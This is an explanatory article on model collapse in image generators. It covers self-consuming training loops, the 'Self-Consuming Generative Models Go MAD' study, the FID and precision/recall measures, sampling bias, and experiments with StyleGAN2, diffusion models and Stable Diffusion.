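# Model collapse in image generators: "Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" and related studies

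## How image generators come to train on their own output, and how the damage is measured

Model collapse is the decline of a generative AI model whose training data includes the output of earlier generative models. In image generators, the pictures become less realistic, less varied, or both. The damage can build up when each new model trains on pictures made by the previous one, a sequence researchers call a self-consuming, or autophagous, loop. Each model in the loop is a generation, and generation 1 trains on real images only. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle.

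An image generator learns a probability distribution over images. Among photographs of faces, some kinds are common (an adult smiling at the camera) and others are rare (a child in profile wearing a diving mask), while most arrangements of coloured pixels are not faces at all. Nobody can write this distribution down, so developers collect a sample of it, the training set, and fit a neural network to the sample. The generator makes a picture by drawing at random from the fitted distribution. A fit to a finite sample is always slightly off, and if the next model trains on the generator's pictures, that error becomes part of its data.

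Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of network. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a picture, a discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator does badly. A diffusion model is trained on real images to which random noise has been added in small steps until only noise remains, and it learns to reverse each step. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Diffusion is now the dominant framework for turning text into pictures, according to *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026). But some of the best-known evidence on self-consuming loops comes from StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces.

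### How generated pictures reach training sets

Generated images can enter a generator's training data by accident. The LAION-5B dataset, which early versions of Stable Diffusion used, holds 5.86 billion pairs of images and captions. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that the dataset's makers extracted image links and descriptions from web pages archived by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scraped public websites since 2008. They collected generated images along with photographs, and Alemohammad and colleagues found examples in LAION-5B from four earlier generators: AICAN, Pix2Pix, StyleGAN and DALL-E.

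Those examples show that generated images were there, but not how many. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost nothing before 2022. The pages it studied also come from Common Crawl, but a page with AI-generated text may carry ordinary photographs, so the figure doesn't apply to images.

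Developers can try to filter generated images out of scraped data. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes developers using a classifier to do this and removing only the images it flags with high confidence. It is doubtful that such filtering works well in general. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports a test of six detection systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and a similar number of authentic ones. The systems caught a smaller share of the newer generated images, while their false alarm rate stayed roughly level.

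Developers also train on synthetic images deliberately. In medicine and geophysics, real images are scarce, and a hospital that cannot release its patients' X-rays may be able to release synthetic ones. A more recent motive is to improve weaker models with data from larger, more capable ones, which *Echo-4o* (2025) presents as highly effective. The training set of *E-MMDiT* (2025), a small text-to-image model, contains 11.1 million real images, 4.4 million from Midjourney and 9.5 million from FLUX.1, so more than half of it is synthetic. Its developers used only the generated images for one later stage of training, because the real set has regions blurred for privacy.

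Other developers avoid training on AI-generated images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that the model's training data excludes images from other AI models, citing visual artifacts, distorted text, biases and hallucinations. Many companies no longer disclose what they train on. Training on another model's images becomes a loop only if the process repeats.

### The first studies and the three loops

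The research began with a single round of training on generated images. In November 2022, Hataya, Bao and Arai asked in *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* whether generated images in a scraped dataset would help or harm models trained on it. They replaced 20, 40 or 80% of the real images in standard datasets with Stable Diffusion images of the same subjects.

In March 2023, in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues asked what happens over several generations when each new model's pictures are added to the original training set. In May, in *The Curse of Recursion*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues asked a similar question, mostly about other kinds of model, such as language models, variational autoencoders and simple statistical mixtures. In June, in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative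 Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues studied what they considered the worst case, in which each diffusion model is trained only on its predecessor's pictures. In July, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Alemohammad's group at Rice University asked how the outcome depends on the supply of real data and on the way each model draws its samples.

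"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" sorts the ways image generators can train on their own output into three loops. Suppose the first generation of a model trains on 1,000 photographs of flowers, and each generation produces 1,000 pictures for the next.

| Loop | Generation 2 trains on | Generation 3 trains on | Real photographs used by the end of generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | 1,000 pictures from generation 1 | 1,000 pictures from generation 2 | 1,000 |
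| Synthetic augmentation | 1,000 pictures from generation 1 and the original 1,000 photographs | 1,000 pictures from generation 2 and the same 1,000 photographs | 1,000 |
| Fresh data | 1,000 pictures from generation 1 and 1,000 new photographs | 1,000 pictures from generation 2 and another 1,000 new photographs | 5,000 |

Suppose three of the original thousand photographs show a rare orchid, but the generation 1 model happens to produce no pictures of it. In the fully synthetic loop, the orchid is lost permanently because later models learn about flowers only from generated pictures. In the synthetic augmentation loop, the three photographs stay in every training set, alongside pictures that contain the previous model's mistakes. In the fresh data loop, the new photographs may well include orchids, and perhaps flowers missing from the original thousand.

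The fresh data loop idealises repeated scraping of a web that is part real and part generated, and the synthetic augmentation loop idealises a laboratory that adds generated pictures to its one archive of photographs. The definitions allow training on pictures from any earlier generation. If these accumulate in the synthetic augmentation loop, the real share shrinks even though every photograph is kept, and generation 5 trains on 4,000 generated pictures and 1,000 photographs.

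### Measuring quality and variety

The usual measures first pass each image through a neural network that recognises objects and take its internal activations, a long list of numbers called features. Images with similar content get similar features. Comparing images pixel by pixel would not work, because two good photographs of different roses share hardly any pixels.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) summarises the real images' features by their mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, does the same for the generated images ($\mu_g$, $\Sigma_g$), and computes

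$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. The first term measures how far the average generated image is from the average real one, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) still uses the measure, giving Fréchet distances over several feature spaces, each from 50,000 generated images. Values depend on the network that supplies the features. For handwritten digits, Alemohammad and colleagues used a digit-recognition network instead of Inception, so an FID of 10 on digits and an FID of 10 on faces are barely comparable.

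FID also combines two different failures, low quality and low diversity, into one number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) separated them in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. Their method draws a sphere around every real image in feature space, reaching to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour, and treats the union of the spheres as the region that real images occupy. Precision, which measures quality, is the share of generated images that fall inside this region. Recall, which measures diversity, is the share of real images that fall inside the region built in the same way around the generated images.

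A generator that draws the same perfect face every time has a precision of 1, because every copy lands in the region of real faces. Its recall is zero or very near it, because the distance from each copy to its nearest neighbours is zero, so the spheres shrink to a point and practically no real face falls inside. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues produced almost exactly this case by forcing a StyleGAN to draw only its average face, and measured high precision with zero recall. FID also penalizes such a generator, since with $\Sigma_g = 0$ the formula reduces to $\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$, the squared error in the average plus the total variance of the real data. But FID alone can't distinguish poor images from a lack of variety. In the same study, two versions of StyleGAN had nearly equal FIDs, although one drew good faces with reduced variety and the other drew varied faces, nearly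 all of them poor.

An experiment by Hataya and colleagues shows how misleading FID can be on its own. They trained a diffusion model on small ImageNet pictures, which cover a thousand kinds of object. With only real training images, the model had an FID of 14.9, a precision of 0.665 and a recall of 0.644. When they replaced 40% of the images with generated ones, FID improved to 11.0 and precision rose to 0.730, but recall fell to 0.585. At 80%, recall was down to 0.490, while FID was 12.5, still better than with only real images.

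Their explanation is that Stable Diffusion's pictures were already less varied than real photographs. Measured against held-out ImageNet photographs, real training images had a recall of 0.791 and the generated ones 0.344. Part of the gap came from plain prompts such as "A photo of African elephant", but more elaborate prompts raised recall only to 0.450.

### Sampling bias

People rarely publish a random sample of a model's images. Users post their best results, and most generators have a setting that favours typical, clean-looking images over unusual ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noted that even researchers who optimised FID almost always displayed samples from a second, restricted version of their model. A realistic loop therefore has to include this preference. Alemohammad and colleagues put these settings on one scale, the sampling bias λ, which runs from 1 (unbiased samples) to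 0 (only the most typical samples).

For a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in any number of dimensions, the bias shrinks the covariance. A model with mean μ and covariance Σ produces samples from N(μ, λΣ), so the mean stays the same and, at λ = 0.25, the standard deviation is halved.

In StyleGAN2, the corresponding setting is truncation, written Ψ. The generator converts its random input into an internal code, and truncation pulls every code towards the average code. At Ψ = 1 the codes are unchanged, and at Ψ = 0 every picture is made from the average code, so λ equals Ψ.

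Diffusion models use guidance, which relies on a network trained with image labels (such as "3") 90% of the time and without them 10% of the time, so that it can remove noise either way. At each step of generating an image, the program computes both predictions, then starts from the labelled one and moves further from the unlabelled one by *w* times the difference between them. This makes a "3" easier to recognize and more like all the other 3s. For these models, λ = 1/(1+*w*), so λ is 1 without guidance, 0.8 when *w* = 0.25 and 0.5 when *w* = 1, and it approaches 0 only as *w* grows without limit.

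A smaller λ means more bias within any one kind of model, but λ values aren't comparable across kinds. There is no reason to think that λ = 0.7 removes as much variety in a face GAN as in a Gaussian.

### MAD, and what "collapse" can mean

The formal definition of MAD needs only a distance between distributions. Let $P_r$ be the real distribution and $G_t$ the distribution that generation *t* has learned. The sequence is MAD if

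$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dist}(G_t, P_r)]$$

grows with *t*. In the image experiments FID serves as the distance. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the random draws involved, as though someone had run the whole loop many times. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averages of this kind, on the ground that a developer trains one sequence of models and cares about that one. It proposes to speak of collapse when the probability of ending up at least some fixed distance from the truth tends to 1.

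Saying that the distance "grows" also leaves open how far it grows. It might increase forever, so that every generation is worse than the last and the pictures eventually bear no relation to the real ones. Or it might rise for a few generations and then level off, leaving a model that is permanently worse than generation 1. The two patterns can look alike in an experiment that stops after five generations, which is about the limit for many of these experiments.

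"Model collapse" is a broader and looser term that covers both patterns and much more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and counted eight definitions. They also found that two groups had interpreted the same graph in opposite ways. The graph showed the FID of StyleGAN2 rising and then flattening in a synthetic augmentation loop. Alemohammad's group counted any lasting increase as failure, while Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserved the word "collapse" for error that grows without limit, cited the curve as evidence that collapse had been avoided. The groups disagreed about terminology, and specifying which pattern is meant resolves the disagreement.

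A loss of variety is different because the individual pictures may stay good or even improve. Precision stays high while recall falls towards zero, and the loop drifts towards a generator that produces only one perfect face. Shumailov and colleagues' "early" model collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases at the edges of the distribution, is the start of this loss. A loss of variety is the hardest kind of damage to notice by eye, because each picture looks fine on its own.

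## Training only on generated images

In a fully synthetic loop, mistakes pass from model to model and no real images correct them. Few developers would train this way on purpose, but it is the simplest loop to analyse because it involves only repeated training on generated images.

### Refitting a Gaussian

Some of the damage needs no neural network. Alemohammad and colleagues replaced the image generator with a Gaussian distribution. Generation *t* draws *n* samples from the previous generation's Gaussian, with sampling bias λ, and takes their mean and covariance as its own:

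$$x_i \sim N(\mu_{t-1}, \lambda\Sigma_{t-1}), \qquad \mu_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \Sigma_t = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i-\mu_t)(x_i-\mu_t)^\top.$$

The mean takes a random walk, because each new mean differs slightly from the previous one in a random direction and nothing corrects the drift away from the true mean. Meanwhile, the covariance shrinks, and Alemohammad and colleagues proved that it goes to zero with probability 1 for every λ up to and including 1.

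For λ below 1, the covariance vanishes because every generation removes some variance by design. At λ = 1 it also vanishes, even though its expected value never changes. The formula for $\Sigma_t$ is unbiased, so its expected value equals the previous covariance.

Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. Suppose this factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the expected variance stays constant. But one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a run with ten of each keeps only about 6% of its variance. A few runs end with far more variance than they started with, which keeps the average constant while nearly all the others collapse. In the Gaussian loop the factors are much closer to 1, but the same arithmetic applies.

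The proof tracks the total variance, which is the trace of $\Sigma_t$. Each generation multiplies it by λ and by a random number that averages 1. The variance can't be negative, and its expected next value is never above its present one, so by Doob's martingale convergence theorem it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If that limit were above zero at λ = 1, the random multipliers would have to converge to 1. They can't, because with a fixed number of samples, each multiplier has at least some fixed chance of missing 1 by a given amount, so such misses happen infinitely often. The limit must therefore be zero, and the variance approaches it faster when λ is below 1.

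According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance survives if the number of samples, instead of staying fixed, grows faster than linearly over the generations. With 1,000 samples, then 2,000, then 3,000 and so on, the variance would still vanish eventually, but with 1,000, then 4,000, then 9,000 and so on, it would not.

A one-dimensional example shows how the bias limits the growth of the mean's error. The true mean is 0 and the true variance is 1. Generation 1 fits 100 real samples, so the expected squared error of its mean is 1/100, or 0.01. Each later generation fits 1,000 generated samples. At λ = 1, each one adds 0.001 to the error. At λ = 0.8, the first adds 0.0008 and the next 0.00064. The additions keep shrinking along with the variance, and they never total more than 0.004.

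| Generations trained on generated samples | Squared error of the mean, λ = 1 | Variance, λ = 1 | Squared error of the mean, λ = 0.8 | Variance, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 1 | 0.014 | practically 0 |

These are expected values, so the variance at λ = 1 does not reflect the eventual collapse. With sampling bias, the mean almost stops drifting, but the model loses nearly 90% of its variance in ten generations, so its samples all cluster near the true mean.

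The average error at λ = 1 is also misleading. It grows without limit, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the mean of any single run settles at a finite value. In 25 simulated runs with 100 samples per generation, the standard deviation always went to zero and the means settled at different values, so each run ends at a single point that is usually not the true mean.

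### Faces, digits, flowers and birds

Alemohammad and colleagues then ran the loop on actual image generators, training each generation from scratch. They began with StyleGAN2, training the first generation on 70,000 photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. Each generation produced 70,000 faces to train the next. With unbiased samples, FID rose over five generations while precision and recall both fell.

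The faces also developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation until it was clearly visible. StyleGAN2's architecture may produce this pattern. If so, each model learns the pattern from its training images as if it were part of the faces, and then adds more of it.

With biased sampling (λ = 0.7), precision rose instead, but recall fell faster than without bias, and FID still went up. By generation 5, the faces had clearly lost variety.

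The other main experiment used a diffusion model and the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with λ set to 1, 0.8, 0.66 or 0.5. Without bias (λ = 1), the digits were illegible by generation 10. Alemohammad and colleagues plotted the pictures on a two-dimensional map, where the real digits form ten clusters. The generated clusters moved away from the real ones and eventually merged into one, even though digit labels guide the model. At λ = 0.8, the pictures stayed among the real digits but became less varied, approaching a single version of each digit, and recall dropped to zero.

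Martínez and colleagues had found the same trade-off a month earlier, in June 2023, using different measurements. They ran a diffusion model on MNIST for nine generations with guidance *w* of 1, 0.1 and almost 0, which correspond to λ of 0.5, 0.91 and almost 1. To measure quality, they trained a classifier on real digits and recorded how often it recognised the generated ones correctly. At *w* = 1, its accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout, but the digits came to look alike. At *w* = 0.1, accuracy declined with no visible loss of variety, and with almost no guidance it declined much faster. Simple digits such as 1 deteriorated less than 3 or 9. They had no numerical measure of variety for the digits, so they judged it by eye.

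The other two experiments used colour photographs and no guidance. One started from 8,189 pictures of 102 kinds of flower, the other from 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird. In both, the generated pictures first lost detail, then turned into noise and stayed that way, while precision and recall fell to zero. FID rose almost in a straight line for the flowers and faster at the start for the birds, perhaps because the birds are harder to learn.

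### Is sampling error enough?

The Gaussian proof correctly predicts a decline, but one far too slow to explain why the StyleGAN2 faces got worse within five generations. In one dimension at λ = 1, the variance in a typical run falls to about $e^{-t/(n-1)}$ of its initial value after *t* generations, where *n* is the number of samples per generation. Halving it takes about 700 generations with 1,000 samples per generation, and about 48,500 with 70,000, the number of faces in the StyleGAN2 loop.

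Suresh and colleagues also found that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. They concluded that collapse could be very slow if each model makes nearly the best possible use of its data.

Rare cases are an exception, because chance alone can remove them quickly. If three of the thousand flower photographs show a rare orchid, and a generator reproduces the frequency of every kind exactly, the orchid has about a 39% chance of disappearing within five rounds of generated pictures, according to a formula from Suresh and colleagues. For a flower with 30 photographs, the chance is below one in 10,000. Sampling error could therefore explain some early loss of recall, but it is a poor explanation for cross-hatching or illegible digits.

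The models themselves are the more likely cause. A network that can't quite represent its training data, or hasn't finished learning it, makes errors that no amount of data would remove, and the loop repeats them. This is an inference, since none of these experiments separates model error from sampling error. The two may not be fully separable, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can turn chance features of a finite sample into larger errors than a Gaussian with only a mean and a covariance would make.

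The pictures of flowers and birds turned into noise, which has plenty of variance. A Gaussian loop ends with every sample at the same point, so by analogy the pictures should have become identical. This is another reason to doubt that the Gaussian proof fully explains collapse in image generators.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, identified a mechanism that would produce this effect. A diffusion model's estimates become unstable when almost no noise remains, so programs stop denoising slightly early and leave a trace of noise in every picture. The next model trains on these slightly noisy pictures and adds a trace of its own. Khelifa and colleagues proved that this is enough to drive the models' output to pure Gaussian noise as the share of fresh real data goes to zero, even if every network learns perfectly.

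In practice there are also other errors, which can matter more. The network's estimates are imperfect, denoising takes a finite number of steps, and it starts from pure noise instead of a real image with noise added. When Khelifa and colleagues tested real networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the images lost fine detail over eight generations, whereas leftover noise would have added fine detail. They attributed the loss to smoothing by the trained sampler. Those runs included some fresh photographs in every generation, so they don't show what would happen with none, but they are consistent with the suspicion that learning errors cause much of the harm.

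The evidence on whether more denoising steps help is mixed. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports that steps beyond 50 made no difference to FID at the start of repeated fine-tuning, but at generation 10, images kept improving as the number of steps increased. This could be because small errors in each step add up over the generations. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found no benefit from more steps in a similar loop.

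### Guidance in Stable Diffusion

Yoon and colleagues studied what happens when people adapt a large text-to-image model to a particular style using pictures from the web that may be generated. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four small collections: 1,008 images of Pokémon, 1,000 photographs of celebrities, 832 photographs of butterflies and 391 drawings in one artist's style. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate one picture for each caption, and these pictures became the next training set. They fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion afresh in each generation, so errors could pass on only through the pictures.

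Image quality usually began to fall in the third generation and was very poor by the sixth. Yoon and colleagues varied the learning rate, captions, number of images and several other settings. With guidance at its usual strength, FID (computed with a newer feature network) roughly doubled over six generations regardless of the other settings. Recall dropped in every experiment.

Guidance made the most difference. The guidance scale here is 1 + *w*, so a scale of 1.0 means no guidance, and λ is 1 divided by the scale. At 1.0, pictures grew blurry and lost their structure. At 7.5, a common choice because the first pictures look good, colours became saturated and repeated patterns spread across the image. Pictures degraded least at 2.5 for the Pokémon and the drawings, and at 1.5 for the two sets of photographs.

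Alemohammad and colleagues tested diffusion models only at guidance scales from 1 to 2, where more guidance protected quality but reduced diversity. At a scale of 7.5 (a λ of about 0.13), guidance ruins quality too. Yoon and colleagues found that, at this setting, the gap between the model's predictions with and without the caption widened over the generations. The sampler multiplies that gap by 7.5 at every step, and they suspect the next model learns from the exaggerated result.

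A good guidance scale only delays collapse, and the best scale depends on the dataset. The best one for Pokémon did badly on celebrities, and even on Pokémon it failed somewhere between the sixth and twelfth generations. Yoon and colleagues got better results by omitting the caption 20% of the time during fine-tuning and reducing the guidance as each picture neared completion. With these changes, the Pokémon pictures kept a similar quality through all twelve generations, with no search for the right scale.

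### From new pictures to copies

A generator can also fail by reproducing its training pictures. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a fully synthetic loop on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each generated picture to the nearest picture in that model's training set. They call the average distance the generalization score. The loop started from 32,768 photographs, and the first models generated pictures that did not closely resemble any particular training picture. The score then fell almost exponentially, and after several generations the models could only copy pictures from their training sets.

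Smaller training sets sped this up. With 1,024 photographs, the model copied its training images from the first generation onward. Its pictures stayed sharp because they were near-perfect reproductions, but later generations contained duplicates and lost parts of the original set.

Over the generations, the pictures gather into many tight clusters, while the clusters together still cover about the same range. The total variance therefore falls only slightly, even as the distance from each picture to its nearest neighbour shrinks almost exponentially. This is a second reason to think that the variance collapse in the Gaussian proof isn't what ruins these loops. Alemohammad and colleagues had seen something similar in a toy model with 25 clusters of points, which lost whole clusters over 2,000 generations. Recall tracked this loss much better than the overall variance did.

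Shi and colleagues summarised the clustering by estimating the entropy of each training set, a measure of how spread out its pictures are. Across training sets of different sizes, entropy and the logarithm of the generalization score had a correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is expected because both quantities are calculated from distances between nearest neighbours. If the training pictures are close together, even a new picture will be close to one of them.

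Shi and colleagues found better evidence that the clustering does harm by reducing it. They generated twice as many pictures as they needed and kept ones that lay far apart from one another. Training on all of the pictures led to an FID of 49.5, and training on the most spread-out 80% lowered it to 38.2. Keeping only 20% raised it to 56.0, presumably because too few pictures were left to learn from. It is still unknown why the clusters form. Shi and colleagues name the finite training sets, errors in training and sampling, and the model's biases as possible causes.

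## Keeping the original real images in the training set

Developers who train on generated images can usually keep their original real images in the training set. In this setup, called a synthetic augmentation loop, the real images pull each new model back towards the real distribution. In 2023, two groups disagreed about whether this prevents the decline in quality or only delays it. The evidence mostly suggests that with enough real images, quality stops declining but usually remains below that of generation 1.

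### Loops that declined anyway

Martínez and colleagues ran an early version of this loop in March 2023, with a simple diffusion model and 1,023 photographs of flowers, about ten for each of 102 kinds. They trained the model for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set, then added its pictures to the set and trained a new model on all of it. The set kept the original photographs and every earlier generation's pictures.

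When Martínez and colleagues doubled the training set with generated images at each generation, the fourth model couldn't produce a decent image of a flower. Adding half as many images slowed the decline, although the fourth generation was still much worse than the first, and adding twice as many sped it up. Training for 80 epochs instead of 40 didn't help, and the model began to produce noise after a few generations. They judged the results by eye and warned that a small dataset and a simple model might not be representative.

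Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 in a loop that kept all 70,000 real FFHQ faces in every training set and added 70,000 unbiased synthetic samples each generation without discarding earlier ones. FID still rose and precision and recall still fell, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop. The cross-hatched pattern also reappeared, but it was fainter.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained each new diffusion model in the loop on the 60,000 real MNIST digits and 60,000 digits generated by the previous model. FID still rose, and sampling bias could raise precision at the expense of recall. But recall stayed around 0.9 or higher, whereas biased sampling had driven it to zero in the loop without real digits. Keeping the generated digits from all earlier generations slowed the rise in FID but didn't stop it. The team concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline.

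### A condition for stability

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data*, came to a different conclusion. They proved that the loop is stable if the first model is good enough and

$$r\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}.$$

- *r* is the synthetic-to-real ratio, the number of generated training images per real one.
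- *ε* is the distance between the real distribution and the best approximation the model could reach with unlimited real data. It is zero if the model can represent the real distribution exactly.
- *α* measures how sharply the model's fit to real data gets worse as its parameters move away from their best values. A small *α* means that quite different parameters fit almost equally well.
- *L* limits how much this sharpness can differ between two similar images.

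A perfectly flexible model has *ε* = 0, so the condition reduces to *r* < 1/2, which means more than two real images for every generated one. A less flexible model needs a larger share of real images. When the condition holds, a model that starts near the best parameters moves closer to them with every generation. For *ε* = 0, each generation multiplies the remaining error by at most *r*/(1 − *r*), which is one third at *r* = 0.25.

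This theorem assumes an unlimited supply of samples, so it leaves out sampling error. A second theorem allows for finite samples, but it guarantees only that the loop stays near the best parameters. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. Because *L*, *ε* and *α* are hard to measure in a large network, the formula doesn't give a threshold for any particular image generator.

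Bertrand and colleagues tested for the threshold with a strong diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the loop was stable at every ratio they tried up to *r* = 1, which is one generated image per real image. On FFHQ faces at 64 × 64 pixels, it was stable only below about 0.5. With no real images, both loops diverged. The diffusion models lost precision over the generations but gained recall, the reverse of the usual loss of variety.

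Alemohammad and colleagues trained each generation from scratch, so it could learn about real images only from its training set. Bertrand and colleagues instead fine-tuned the previous generation's network, each time for the equivalent of only 20 passes through the real dataset. A network that has already learned the real images well has less opportunity to drift in such a short round, which may explain some of the stability they observed.

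### Stable but worse

A Gaussian example suggests that both groups could be largely right. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, the true variance is 1 and generation 1 fits 100 real samples, so its mean has an expected squared error of 0.01. Each later generation fits the same 100 real samples plus 900 drawn from the previous generation without sampling bias (λ = 1).

Let $d_t$ be the distance between generation *t*'s mean and the mean of the 100 real samples. The real samples make up a tenth of the data and the generated ones nine tenths, so

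$$d_t = 0.9\,(d_{t-1} + e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the sampling error of the 900 generated samples, with a variance of about 1/900. The factor of 0.9 means that each generation forgets a tenth of the accumulated drift. The expected square of $d_t$ therefore settles at the value *D* that satisfies *D* = 0.81(*D* + 1/900), which is about 0.0047. Adding the 0.01 that comes from the real samples themselves gives 0.0147.

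The loop is stable because its error never exceeds 0.0147, but it remains worse than a model trained only on the 100 real samples. Judged by the mean, its effective sample size is 1/0.0147, or about 68. The error rises gradually, from 0.0109 in generation 2 to 0.0127 in generation 5 and 0.0140 in generation 10, so five generations would be too few to show it levelling off.

For other ratios, the error settles at 1 + *r*/(1 + 2*r*) times its starting value, and it never exceeds 1.5 times that value, however many generated samples each generation adds. The example has *r* = 9, far above the limit of 1/2 in Bertrand and colleagues' condition, so a loop can be stable without meeting that condition.

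Sampling bias makes the lasting damage worse. With real samples in the training set, the variance settles near 1/(1 + *r*(1 − λ)) instead of vanishing. At *r* = 9 and λ = 0.8, that is 0.36, so the model permanently loses almost two thirds of its variance. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated similar loops in 100 dimensions. Whenever there were more real samples than dimensions, adding generated samples reduced the effective sample size, and stronger bias reduced it faster.

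Much of the dispute therefore comes down to whether damage that levels off counts as failure.

### How fast the real share shrinks

The share of real images in the training set also differed between experiments. If each generation adds synthetic images equal to *a* times the existing pool, as in the flower experiment, the real share in generation *t* is (1 + *a*)<sup>−(*t*−1)</sup>. The real share was 1/*t* in the StyleGAN2 loop and stayed at 1/(1 + *r*) in Bertrand and colleagues' loops, where *r* is the ratio of synthetic to real images.

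Suppose every model adds the same small error, of size *b*, to whatever it learns, as may be the case with the cross-hatching in the StyleGAN2 faces. Generation 1 is then off by *b*, and the error builds up over later generations at a rate that depends on the share of real images in the training set.

| Loop | Real share, generation 4 | Error, generation 4 | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
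| Fully synthetic | 0% | 4*b* | grows by *b* per generation |
| Flowers, *a* = 2 | 4% | 3*b* | grows by 0.67*b* per generation |
| Flowers, *a* = 1 | 13% | 2.5*b* | grows by 0.5*b* per generation |
| Flowers, *a* = 0.5 | 30% | 2*b* | grows by 0.33*b* per generation |
| StyleGAN2 faces | 25% | 2.1*b* | grows ever more slowly, without limit |
| Bertrand and colleagues, *r* = 1 | 50% | 1.9*b* | levels off at 2*b* |
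| Bertrand and colleagues, *r* = 0.5 | 67% | 1.5*b* | levels off at 1.5*b* |

This is only an illustration, because a real network's mistakes needn't add up so neatly. But it ranks the three flower experiments correctly, which sampling error does not. In a Gaussian loop whose pool grows like the flower pool, the squared error of the mean would settle at 1.67 times its starting value for *a* = 0.5, 1.5 for *a* = 1 and 1.33 for *a* = 2. Adding more pictures would do less harm, since a larger batch has a smaller sampling error. Martínez and colleagues found that adding more did more harm, which suggests that their model's own mistakes ruined the flower images.

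The share of real images in the training set can't explain all the results. Real images made up a constant half of the training set in the MNIST loop, as they did in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments at *r* = 1, but the MNIST loop's FID still rose.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate, so experiments that throw away old data exaggerate the danger. They proved a result for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship and generates noisy data for the next. If new data replace the old, generation *t* has *t* times the error of generation 1. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the error is

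$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}$$

times that of generation 1. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each batch contributes a shrinking fraction of the pool, 1/*t*, and squaring the error makes its effect shrink even faster. So the error stays bounded even though the real share falls towards zero. In a similar result for Gaussian models, Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that accumulation at most doubles the squared error of the mean.

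The regression result covers only sampling error. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) objects that it leaves out how generative models learn, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own image experiment supports this objection. They trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code and reconstruct them, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs. When they replaced the old data with generated faces, the error rose quickly, and eventually every face looked the same. When they let the data accumulate instead, the error kept rising, but much more slowly. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but lost details such as glasses and accessories.

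Gerstgrasser and colleagues noted that the flower experiment found rapid decline even though data accumulated, but they did not explain the discrepancy. Shi and colleagues also found that the drift towards copying training pictures persists when each model trains on a sample from a growing pool of real and generated images.

### Collapse with 97% real images

In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 900 faces, spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, race and gender. The model then generated faces for the next round of training, and they repeated this for five rounds. In different runs, generated faces made up 100%, 50%, 25%, 10% or 3.3% of the training set.

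All of these runs improved slightly in the first round but collapsed by the fifth, producing highly distorted faces. This included the run in which only 30 of the 900 faces (3.3%) came from the model. The model retrained with 25% generated faces often produced the same distorted textures when asked for other subjects, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

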